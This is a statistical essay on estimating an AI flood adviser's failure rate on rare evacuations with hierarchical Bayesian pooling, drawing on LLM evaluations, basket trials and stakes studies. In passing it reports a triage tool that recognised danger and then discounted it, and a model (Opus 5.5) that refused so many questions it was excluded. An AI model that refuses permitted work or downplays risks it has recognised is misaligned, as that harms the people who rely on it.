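*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies empirical Bayes to a contest between 100 candidate skills for an AI agent, each with only a handful of pass-or-fail trials. The apparent winner of such a contest is partly lucky. To measure this luck, the researchers simulated 1,000 contests per task in which all the candidates were equally good, and re-estimated the prior each time. They also repeated the analysis with the prior strength capped at 30, 100 or 300, and uncapped. The centre could easily copy both checks. If the adviser's true failure rate were 3.4% in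 every routine category, differences between categories as large as those observed would arise only about once in 10,000 times.

### More runs or more tasks?

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, study systems that outsiders can test only by sending prompts and reading the replies. They give each prompt its own probability of producing a behaviour, such as a refusal, with an independent Beta prior that they update by running the prompt repeatedly. From the posteriors they calculate summaries such as the average probability, the minimum, or the number of prompts above a threshold. They apply the method to refusals of harmful requests and to pairwise comparisons of two models on open-ended dialogues. They also use the posteriors to choose which prompt to run next, so that they spend fewer runs on prompts where the system's behaviour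 is already clear.

Suppose the centre reran the adviser 20 times on each of its eight past floods and saw no failures. With flat priors, there would be a 34% chance that the adviser's true failure probability on any given flood was above 5%, so the centre would expect this to be true of about three of the eight. After 100 clean reruns of each, the expected number would fall to about 0.05. The reruns would greatly improve the estimates for those eight floods, but the method doesn't pool across prompts, so it provides no estimate for a ninth.

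Milletarì and Kundu explain why repeated runs can't fill this gap. Suppose a test has $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, and the success probability $\rho$ varies between tasks with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the average score, as an estimate for the wider population of tasks, is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The first term, which comes from differences between tasks, shrinks only with more tasks. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives these standard errors:

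| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.065 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |

Milletarì and Kundu simulated one data set with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each task. The standard error was 0.073 when they kept the runs grouped by task, and 0.025 when they wrongly treated all 400 runs as separate tasks. Both calculations gave the same average score, 0.48, so a reader could not have detected the mistake from the score alone.

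The mistake is worse when failures are concentrated in a few cases. Suppose the adviser gives bad advice 40% of the time on one flood in ten and never on the others, so it fails 4% of the time on a new flood. There is a 43% chance that none of the eight past floods is one it can fail on. In that case, 100 reruns of each would produce 800 results without a failure, and an analyst who counted them as 800 evacuations would report an upper bound of 0.4%, less than a tenth of the true rate.

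The formula also applies one level up, with categories in place of tasks. The adviser's routine failure rates have a true standard deviation of about 2.7 points between categories, and the mean of the five categories has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Scoring unlimited further judgments in the same five categories would lower that standard error only to 1.2 points. The centre would have to test new categories to learn much more about the distribution that evacuations supposedly come from.

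In Milletarì and Kundu's data, additional training affected different categories unevenly. They tested a language model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, before and after the training. The average success rate rose by 14.5 points in banking support but by only 3.9 points in retail. In every setting, the observed success rate fell on between 16 and 30 tasks, though some of those falls will be noise.

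### When different prompts are nearly the same

A new prompt may repeat a task already tested. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that prompts in common benchmarks form groups with similar meanings. They represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, group prompts whose numbers are close, and give every prompt in a group the same success probability. Because the number of groups is unknown, they give it a prior and average over the plausible values.

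Tests of this approach covered four sets of attacks against two small language models, with 25 runs of each combination. The grouping reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. The largest gain came on prompts involving terminal control codes, and the smallest on a set of hidden instructions in translation tasks. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. It could also distort comparisons between models. On the control-code attacks, the raw success rates against the two models were 31% and 21%, but 26% and 24% after grouping.

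These results are good evidence that grouping improves predictions for similar prompts, but the intervals are harder to trust. For the first of those two models, the raw 95% interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the grouped one only from 24% to 28%. An interval should normally widen when there are fewer independent samples. The grouped interval is narrower because the hierarchical model averages over the benchmark's groups as if no others existed, which leaves out Milletarì and Kundu's $\tau^2$. When Llewellyn and colleagues used groups that people had labelled by hand, the estimate was 20%, outside the grouped interval.

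Their flat prior also biases estimates upward when events are rare. A prompt with no successes in 25 runs gets an estimate of 1/27, or 3.7%. On the attacks with the lowest success rate, about 4%, the version that treated every prompt as its own group estimated 7%. Grouping removed most of this bias by giving each probability more data, but a high-stakes category with few cases has too little data for this to work.

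### Systems that remember earlier tasks

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. To see what happens when tasks share a session, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, which grew to about 200 kilobytes of conversation. They then repeated the reliability calculation with BoolQ success rates of 94.0% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%, to represent increasing effects of memory. The estimates shifted smoothly, and the researchers concluded that the results were stable.

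This tests only what happens if memory changes the success rate. Memory can also make answers succeed or fail together, which reduces how much evidence they provide. If every pair of the 300 answers had a correlation of 0.05, the usual correction for clustering would make them equivalent to about 19 independent answers.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose hidden Markov models as a future extension for such systems. In a hidden Markov model, the system is in one of several unobserved states, each with its own failure probability, and it moves between states at random from one task to the next. The analyst infers which state the system was probably in from its successes and failures.

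Suppose the adviser keeps notes between judgments. In its normal state it errs 1% of the time, but if a wrong assumption gets into the notes, it errs 40% of the time. Before each judgment, it has a 1% chance of entering the bad state if it is in the normal one, and a 10% chance of recovering if it is in the bad one. In the long run it is in the bad state 9% of the time and errs on 4.5% of judgments. Immediately after an error, though, the next judgment has a 29% chance of also being wrong.

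Clustered errors also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If errors were independent, an adviser with a 4.5% failure rate would get eight judgments in a row right 69% of the time. In the two-state model, the figure is 81%, because clustering leaves longer stretches without errors. Eight evacuations are far too few to estimate the model's four probabilities. The centre would have to estimate them from long sessions of routine work, or clear the adviser's notes before each evacuation.

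### How far these tests reach

None of these studies tests the case the emergency centre faces. The smallest category in the HIP-LLM simulation had 100 observations, and the simulated system failed about 41% of the time. In the HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 16% of the reasoning questions and 53% of the coding questions. GAIA has few attempts per task but thousands overall. The rarest events in the prompt-grouping study occurred about 4% of the time, similar to the adviser's routine failure rate, but each prompt had 25 runs.

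Most of the failures were wrong answers to exam questions or programs that didn't run, which have little in common with a wrong evacuation. Researchers use these tasks because a computer can easily mark large numbers of them, but the studies therefore provide no evidence on whether a model's record on these tasks carries over to judgments where an error would be catastrophic.

A more relevant test would take a category with a long record, hide all but eight of its results, estimate its failure rate from those eight and the other categories, and compare the estimate with the full record. The centre can try this with its own data. In category B, where the adviser did worst, eight randomly chosen judgments would contain no failures about half the time. The other four categories give a prior mean of 2.9% and a prior strength of 112. With no failures in eight judgments, the 95% upper bound for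 B would therefore be 5.5%, below the 8.5% failure rate over all 200 judgments in B.

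## When does pooling mislead about the category that matters most?

The test on category B went wrong because B is the adviser's worst category and nothing in the results from the other four indicated this. The estimate for evacuations could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the adviser's true failure rate on evacuations is 15%. It would still have a 27% chance of getting all eight right ($0.85^8$), and the pooled model would then give an estimated failure rate of 3.4% with an upper bound of 8%.

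A worse record would seldom correct the mistake. Under the prior Beta(2, 48), the 95% upper bound for F reaches 15% only after three or more failures in eight judgments. An adviser with a 15% failure rate would fail three or more times in only 11% of such samples, so the bound would be too low in the other 89%. The bound holds 95% of the time on average over categories drawn from the prior. But under that prior, only about 1 category in 300 has a failure rate above 15%, so mistakes about such categories hardly affect the average.

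Hoff and Tokdar prove that this is hard to repair when the group is selected using the data. Suppose an analyst working with normal errors reports an interval for a group only when that group had the best result. Any method that guarantees 95% coverage in those cases produces intervals with infinite expected width. The centre chose F because of its stakes, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. A similar result would matter if the centre put the adviser in charge of whichever category had the cleanest record.

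Pooling can reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate for F, because the observed rate is based on only eight judgments and is therefore noisy. If the true rate is 15%, the typical error is 9.6 percentage points for the pooled estimate and 12.6 for the observed rate. Pooling has the larger error only if the true rate is above 20% or below 0.7%. But the pooled estimate averages 5.5% when the true rate is 15%, while the observed rate is correct on average. For a safety decision, an error that nearly always makes the adviser look better than it is seems worse than a larger error that can go in either direction.

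### Capping how far an estimate moves

The James–Stein estimator lowers the total error over all $k$ quantities, but Efron and Morris note that its expected squared error for a single quantity can be roughly $k/4$ times that of the raw measurement. For their 18 baseball players, this ratio is 4.6 in the worst case.

Their remedy, the *limited-translation estimator*, shrinks each measurement as before but never moves it more than a set distance. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, the worst case falls from 4.6 to 1.52, and the estimator keeps 80% of the reduction in total error. The estimate for Roberto Clemente rises from .290 to .351, and he went on to hit .346.

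The cap can also make a prediction worse. A player named Munson started at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage predicts .244 for him, and the capped version only .218. The cap limits shrinkage in the same way for Munson, who had been unlucky, and for Clemente, whom Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons to be exceptional.

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) gets a similar effect by changing the prior. A normal prior pulls every player's estimate the same proportion of the way to the mean. With a double exponential prior, which has heavier tails, the pull levels off at a maximum. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the pull fades almost to nothing as the distance from the mean grows. Clemente's estimate rises to .304 with the double exponential prior and .314 with the Cauchy.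 The most accurate model in the paper had a total squared error 7% below that of the James–Stein estimator. *A case for robust Bayesian priors with applications to clinical trials* (Cook, Fúquene and Pericchi) recommends such priors for a trial in Venezuela that drew on an earlier one in Finland, because the Finnish results would lose their influence if the Venezuelan ones contradicted them.

These methods protect categories that *look* unusual, and F doesn't. Shrinkage raised its estimate from 0% to 3.4%. A cap on that movement could only keep the estimate closer to zero, which is further from the true rate if that rate is 15%.

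### Cancer trials with several small groups

Medical statisticians have studied this problem most closely in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several cancers that share a genetic mutation. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) describes the VE-BASKET trial, which gave the drug vemurafenib to 122 patients. The trial opened with six groups for specific cancers and a seventh for all others, and aimed for 13 patients per group. Groups that small make pooling attractive, but a drug can work in some cancers and fail in others even when they share a mutation.

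A false positive in such a trial means concluding that the drug works in a group where it doesn't. The emergency centre would make the same kind of mistake if it trusted the adviser with evacuations because of the adviser's good record on ambulances.

Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, simulated trials with six groups of up to 24 patients each. In each group, the response rate was either 20%, meaning the drug didn't work, or 40%, meaning it did. They set every method to give about 10% false positives when the drug worked in no group, and ran 5,000 simulated trials for each scenario. When the drug worked in five groups but not the sixth, a standard hierarchical model gave a false positive for the sixth in 63% of trials, compared with 10% when each group was analyzed separately.

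Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, found much the same with four groups of up to 30 patients. When three groups responded at 45% and one at 20%, the hierarchical model's false-positive rate for the 20% group was 55%. They explain that the model's estimate of how much groups differ depends on the number of groups, not the number of patients. Four groups provide only four observations for that estimate, even with a thousand patients in each. They cite Freidlin and Korn, who concluded that ten or fewer groups are too few to show how much to pool, and the centre has five.

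Underestimating the differences between groups may not be the whole explanation. In the scenario with one unresponsive group, Chu and Yuan report a final estimate of 0.49 for the variance between groups on the log-odds scale. The variance of the true response rates on that scale is about 0.35, so the model had not underestimated the differences. But the model also assumes that the unresponsive group is one more draw from the same bell curve as the others, so it pulls that group toward the rest even when the variance is about right.

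Some statisticians don't accept that a high false-positive rate counts against pooling. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* quotes Campbell's argument that if earlier data make it likely that a drug works in a group, a false-positive rate calculated by assuming it doesn't work is bound to be high, and strict control of that rate makes less sense. American regulators accepted this kind of borrowing when they approved the lupus drug belimumab for children based on a trial with 93 children, supported by two large studies in adults. The argument works when there is a separate reason to think the groups are alike, such as adults and children having the same disease. In the adviser's case, the dispute is about whether evacuations resemble ambulance dispatch.

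The way designers tune these models can hide the problem. According to Daniells and colleagues, designers usually set the threshold for approving a drug by simulating trials in which it works in no group. In *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, every method had a similarly small error rate in that scenario, and the methods differed clearly only when the drug worked in some groups and not in others. Daniells and colleagues instead set the threshold to control the *average* error over several scenarios, including ones where the groups differ. The centre could likewise test its model on simulated advisers that are good at five kinds of judgment and bad at the sixth.

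### Letting a category stand apart

The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, gives each group some chance of not belonging with the others. As Daniells and colleagues set it out, the model has these steps:

1. Group $k$ has a prior probability $\pi_k$ of being exchangeable with the rest, and $1-\pi_k$ of standing alone.
2. If it is exchangeable, its log-odds come from a common normal distribution, whose mean and variance the model learns from all the groups of this kind.
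3. If it stands alone, its log-odds come from a separate normal prior. The analyst centres this on a plausible rate $\rho_k$ and gives it a variance of $1/\rho_k + 1/(1-\rho_k)$.
4. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each case, and the final estimate averages the two.

Analysts often set $\pi_k$ to 0.5 because they know too little to choose anything else. Giving $\pi_k$ its own distribution doesn't help, since only the mean of that distribution affects the result.

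EXNEX still has a single pool that each group is either in or out of. In *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions*, Kane, Chen and colleagues (2019) object to models in which one parameter controls borrowing from every source, because such models tend to borrow either equally from all the groups or not at all. In their *multisource* alternative, each pair of groups either shares a response rate or doesn't. The program calculates how probable the data are under each possible pattern, then averages the results, weighting each pattern by its posterior probability. Six groups form 15 pairs and so 32,768 patterns, but there are only 32 possible combinations of groups that share F's rate.

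Eight judgments reveal little about whether F shares a failure rate with a routine category. Suppose the centre compares F with one routine category at a time, using flat priors and starting with even odds that the two share a rate. F's clean record raises that probability to 89% for category A and 81% for category B. But F can hardly match both, because A fails 1% of the time and B fails 8.5%.

Other methods borrow more from groups with similar results. Jin and colleagues calculate a separate posterior distribution for each group's response rate, measure the distance $d_{ij}$ between each pair of posteriors, and give the two groups a prior correlation of $e^{-\phi d_{ij}}$. A group with unusual results then has a low correlation with the others, so its estimate depends more on its own data. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (Zheng and Wason, 2019) uses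 a distance between 0 and 1 as the prior probability that one group's data should count for little in another's estimate. Chu and Yuan keep a single pool but use a formula that makes its variance rise steeply as the groups' results diverge.

When a category has only eight judgments, as F does, the distance between its distribution and another category's partly reflects sample size. By the measure that Jin and colleagues recommend, F is closer to B (0.44) than to A (0.78), although F's clean record looks more like A's. F's distribution is very broad, while A's is the narrowest of all because it is based on 400 judgments.

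These repairs reduce the harm to an odd group but lose some of the benefit of pooling. The table shows results from Jin and colleagues' simulations. Power is the chance of approving the drug for a group where it works. The method in the fourth row, by Liu and colleagues, pools the groups only if a test finds no difference between them.

| Method | False positives, one unresponsive group among six | Power in the other five | Power, one responsive group among six |
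|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 10% | 82% | 82% |
| Standard hierarchical model | 63% | 97% | 71% |
| EXNEX | 34% | 94% | 79% |
| Test first | 32% | 90% | 81% |
| Correlated prior | 26% | 91% | 79% |

Even the best of the repairs has two and a half times the false-positive rate of separate analysis. Chu and Yuan's method comes closer to separate analysis, with a false-positive rate of 12% in the scenario where the standard model had 55%. But it loses most of the power gained by pooling. When the drug works in all four groups, its power is about 81%, compared with 97% for the standard model and 72% without pooling. Its false-positive rate also rises to 20% when three groups respond at 30% instead of 45%, because the difference between groups is then harder to detect.

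Daniells and colleagues consider a case quite like F, in which a small group joins a trial late. Analysing the new group alone controlled errors better when it differed from the old ones, while pooling gave much more power when it was similar. No approach was best in every scenario, so the choice depends on how likely the designer thinks a difference is.

### A mixture for evacuations

A simple version of EXNEX for the adviser would give F an 80% chance of belonging with A to E, and so of having the prior Beta(2, 48), and a 20% chance of standing alone with the uniform prior Beta(1, 1). Eight clean judgments have a probability of 0.737 under the first prior and 1/9, or 0.111, under the second. The probability that F stands alone becomes

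$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.111}{0.2 \times 0.111 + 0.8 \times 0.737} \approx 4\%.$$

The mixture therefore gives nearly the same results as full pooling:

| | Full pooling | Mixture | No pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for F | 3.4% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 95% upper bound | 8% | 9% | 28% |
| 99% upper bound | 11% | 15% | 40% |
| Chance that F's rate exceeds 10% | 2% | 3% | 39% |

The clean record favours pooling. It is almost seven times as likely under the pooled prior as under the uniform prior, because the adviser is good at the routine categories and the uniform prior has a mean error rate of one half. But most of that advantage comes from ruling out a very unreliable adviser, a possibility that hardly anyone was worried about.

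If the ninth recommendation were wrong, the probability that F stands alone would rise only to 10%, and the estimate for F to 6.4%. It takes several failures for the mixture to abandon the pool:

| Failures in eight | Probability that F stands alone | Full pooling | Mixture | No pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 6.9% | 16% | 30% |
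| 3 | 82% | 8.6% | 34% | 40% |

The mixture is thus a real improvement when the record is bad, but by then the centre would have stopped using the adviser anyway.

The choice of separate prior also matters. Suppose the centre replaces the uniform prior with Beta(3, 17), which has a mean of 15% and better describes what a worried manager has in mind. The clean record then lowers the probability that F stands alone only from 20% to 10%. The chance that F's rate exceeds 10% is about 7%, twice as high as with the uniform prior, and the upper bound is 11%. A clean record easily discredits a vague alternative because the alternative puts most of its probability on failure rates that nobody expected.

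The usual EXNEX formula for the separate prior does even worse. With $\rho = 4\%$, it gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 5, which puts 23% of the prior's weight on failure rates below one in a thousand. A clean record is fairly likely under this prior (54%), so the probability that F stands alone falls only to 16%. But even if F does stand alone, the chance that its failure rate exceeds 10% is only about 4%. Under the whole mixture, that chance is 2%, the same as under full pooling. The formula seems better suited to cancer trials, where response rates of 20% or 40% are typical, than to an adviser that seldom fails.

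The centre can also calculate how much doubt about pooling would change its decision. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* discusses this kind of *tipping-point analysis* and recommends fixing the weight for the main analysis in advance. With the uniform prior, the chance of a failure rate above 10% exceeds 5% if the centre's starting probability that F stands alone is above 39%. The conventional starting probability of 50% gives a chance of about 7% and an upper bound of 12%. People who disagree about evacuations could at least say whether their own probability is above or below 39%, although a different separate prior would change that threshold.

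### What model checks can detect

*Leave-one-category-out prediction* fits the prior to all the categories except one, then calculates how probable the omitted category's record is under that prior. For category B, the prior fitted to the other four gives 17 or more failures in 200 judgments a probability of less than 2%. This is a warning but not a decisive one, because the centre would run the check on five categories and could expect an occasional low probability by chance.

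A *posterior predictive check* is easier to pass. It fits the model to all the data, simulates new records from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Because the model has already used B's 17 failures to estimate B's rate, it gives 17 or more failures a probability of about 40%, and B passes. Leaving the category out is the better check for the centre's purpose, since it copies what the centre wants to do with evacuations.

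For F, leaving the category out gives back the prior Beta(2, 48), so the check is also a test for *prior-data conflict*, meaning a record that the prior made very improbable. Under this prior, a clean record is the most likely result of all. Two or more failures have a probability just under 5%, so a check at the usual 5% level would flag F only if its record contained at least two. The check would seldom find a problem:

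| True failure rate for F | Chance that the check flags F |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 15% | 34% |
| 30% | 74% |

These are the chances before anyone sees the record. Now that the centre has eight clean judgments, the check has passed, whatever the true rate is. Heavy-tailed priors and similarity measures can't help much either, because they too reduce the borrowing only when there is a visible conflict.

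General scores for comparing models are no more reliable as a safeguard. Pericchi and Perez scored their baseball models with two common measures of predictive accuracy, one of them based on leaving out one observation at a time. The models' scores were nearly equal, and slightly better for those with normal priors. Yet those models predicted the rest of the season less well, and their 80% intervals for Clemente did not contain his actual average. Pericchi and Perez also mention a study of orchid populations in which a hierarchical model was clearly the best by the selection criteria, but its results made no biological sense, probably because it had shrunk the estimates too far toward the species with the most data.

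The check on F would be useful only with many more evacuations. With 50 scored evacuations, it would flag a true failure rate of 15% about 64% of the time, and with 100, about 84%. By then F's own record would have two thirds of the weight in the estimate, and the centre would need the other categories much less.

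## Does performance on ordinary judgments predict performance on high-stakes ones?

The adviser's own records can't show how high stakes affect its error rate, because all five routine categories have low stakes. Several research groups have measured how language models behave when the stakes are higher.

### The same rule with more at stake

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested 12 language models on dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. In one experiment, each dilemma had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. Higher stakes can change a professional's duty. For example, a doctor may break a confidence to prevent serious harm. The researchers therefore kept both versions on the same side of any such threshold, so the right answer was the same. Three language models graded the answers against professional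 codes and gave half marks for hedging.

The answers were appropriate 93.7% of the time at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. If the adviser followed the same pattern, it would do better on evacuations than on ambulances.

The average is a poor guide to any one task, however. Across 144 combinations of twelve models, four professions and three values, the median difference between high-stakes and low-stakes scores was close to zero, but in 43 combinations it was more than 20 percentage points. Scores were higher at high stakes in 38 of those and lower in five. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 30% at high stakes and 92.5% at low stakes.

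These opposite results may have the same cause. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models become more likely to disclose information as the consequences get more serious. Disclosure is right when a patient is owed the truth but wrong when the information must be kept secret. The 10-point average gain therefore depends partly on how often disclosure was the right answer in the test. A flood adviser might similarly lean toward evacuation as the danger grows, which would improve its advice when the flood reaches the city but worsen it otherwise.

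If evacuations were a random draw from the 144 combinations, the chance that high stakes lowered the adviser's score by more than 20 points would be 3.5%. Under the Beta(2, 48) prior, the chance of a failure rate above 20% is only about 1 in 4,000.

The results for single combinations are also uncertain, because the experiment uses variants of just 18 dilemmas. On secrets owed to a national-security institution, the panel's scores were 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes, but one of the three judges found no difference. The overall gap is more reliable, because it stays between 7 and 12 points whichever dilemma the researchers leave out.

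### When the high-stakes cases are also different cases

Real high-stakes cases usually differ from routine ones in ways other than their stakes. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots. Fifty described patients who needed immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough for 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 16% and Grok 4.1 for 22%. On the other 100 questions, the rates were 3%, 6% and 9%. Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because if a patient should stay at home, no recommendation can count as not urgent enough.

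*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in accuracy for OpenAI's consumer health tool. The tool chose the right level of urgency for 93.0% of semi-urgent cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but only 48.4% of emergencies. Someone who had seen only the semi-urgent and urgent results would have expected it to get about 84% of emergencies right.

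But the 64 emergency responses came from variants of only two conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about severe asthma and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such mistakes in 128 responses. Its failure rate on emergencies therefore depends heavily on which ones the testers pick.

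### Recognising danger and acting on it

A model can get an emergency wrong because it doesn't see the danger, or because it sees the danger and still doesn't think it justifies a trip to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same medical cases to separate these two explanations. They asked language models how likely it was that each patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query what the patient should do. If missing an emergency is $k$ times as bad as a needless hospital visit, a model should send the patient whenever the probability exceeds

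$$t = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 10$, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%.

All the models were good at recognising urgency. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they rated the emergency as more likely to need urgent care 95% to 99% of the time, or 88% to 94% on a larger set that included borderline cases. Their recommendations varied much more. ChatGPT Health recommended hospital for 48% of the emergencies and about 10% of the other patients. The other models recommended it for 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the other patients.

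Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in false alarms. The threshold doesn't explain all the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also found signs that ChatGPT Health detected danger without acting on it. In an asthma case, its response mentioned a warning sign of failing breathing and then gave reasons to discount it.

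A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. The next table uses the 64 emergencies and 512 other cases in the main analysis. The last two tools in the table are hypothetical.

| Tool | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a missed emergency counts as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | 10% | 85% | 381 |
| More cautious tool | 100% | 16% | 85% | 84 |
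| Tool that never sends anyone to hospital | 0% | 0% | 89% | 640 |

The most accurate of the three is the one that never sends anyone to hospital.

The adviser's failure probability $p$ also combines missed evacuations with needless ones. If all eight scored floods required evacuation, an adviser that always recommended leaving would have no failures. If five required evacuation and three didn't, and the adviser judged all eight correctly, the 95% upper bounds would be 45% for missing a necessary evacuation and 63% for recommending a needless one.

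The centre could ask the adviser only for the probability that a flood will reach people's homes, and set the threshold for evacuation itself. It would still need scored cases to do this well. Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so when the adviser gives a probability of 9%, floods may reach homes in more or fewer than 9% of such cases.

### Attitudes to risk as the sums grow

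If an adviser's caution stayed the same at all stakes, the centre could measure it on routine work. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities tested whether language models' caution changes with the stakes. They offered each model a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with an equal chance of paying 50% or 150% of its average value. They raised that average from $10 to $10 million and recorded how much of it each model would give up for certainty.

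| Model | Gives up at $10 | Gives up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol at $10 would not have shown that it becomes cautious with larger sums.

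Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models generally change their choices less when a question is reworded and are more consistent across different kinds of decision. They compared older and newer models in 21 situations, such as investing a pension fund. In the Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, 5 to 13 of the situations changed the older model's attitude to risk, while at most one changed the newer model's. This is probably because newer models more often calculate the average payoff and act on it.

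This is mildly encouraging for pooling, since routine behaviour predicts other behaviour better when a model is consistent. But GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were almost perfectly stable under rewording and still changed with the size of the payoff. Not every new model follows the trend, either. Opus 5 was less stable than the other leading models, and its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

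Stability on simple gambles may not extend to realistic advice either. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes scenarios in medicine, finance, careers and law. Stating the same probability as a chance of loss instead of a chance of gain changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons, although most of these changes involved uncertainty rather than a direct reversal.

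Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling leaves the incentives unchanged, yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 0.274 to 0.910, a difference of 0.636. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied by only 0.081. The five-model average varied by 0.154, because some models became more cooperative where others became less so.

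This is strong evidence that one model's response to scale doesn't predict another's, but weaker evidence about high stakes. Most of the change came at the smallest payoffs, and going from ordinary to very large payoffs had no consistent effect. The models may have been reacting partly to unfamiliar decimals.

### Fitting a covariate for stakes

A hierarchical model could combine results like these. Let $i$ stand for one pairing of a language model with a task, and let $x$ be 1 for the high-stakes version and 0 for the low-stakes version. Then

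$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{1-p_i(x)} = \alpha_i + \beta_i x, \qquad \beta_i \sim \text{Normal}(m,\, s^2).$$

The data can show the average effect of stakes, $m$, and how much the effect varies between pairings, $s$. Each pairing needs its own $\beta_i$ because a single $\beta$ could not describe models that improve on honesty but get worse on confidentiality as stakes rise. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a separate slope for each model and finds that models generally take fewer risks as risk pressure rises, though by different amounts.

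The next table shows how much the choice of study would matter to the centre. Each row starts from the prior mean of 4%, multiplies the adviser's odds of failure by the study's ratio of high-stakes to low-stakes odds, and keeps the prior strength at 50. For Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, any shortfall in appropriateness counts as failure.

| Source of the effect | Odds of failure multiplied by | Chance of a clean record in 8 | Estimate for F | 95% upper bound |
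|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 | 74% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, average | 0.34 | 90% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, high-risk questions against the rest | 2.9 | 43% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B on medical confidentiality | 29 | 0.3% | 47% | 58% |

The eight clean evacuations nearly rule out an effect as large as Gemma's. They provide much less evidence for choosing between the two middle rows, whose upper bounds differ by a factor of four.

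Suppose instead that the centre assumes no average effect but lets the effect vary between tasks with $s = 1$. High stakes would then multiply the odds of failure by between 0.37 and 2.7 for about two thirds of tasks. The estimate for F would be 3.6%, with an upper bound of 11%. Doubling $s$ would raise the bound only to 12%, because the clean record makes very harmful effects less likely.

All these figures depend on the assumption that evacuations are exchangeable with the studied tasks after adjusting for stakes. They also extrapolate beyond the stakes studied. In the professional dilemmas, high stakes meant serious harm to a patient or client, not to a city, and there were only two levels of stakes, which is too few to show whether the effect keeps growing. The gambles had many levels but stopped at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's caution rose by 8 points as the payoff grew a millionfold,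 so a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts a further 4 points at $10 billion, but there are no data at that level to check this.

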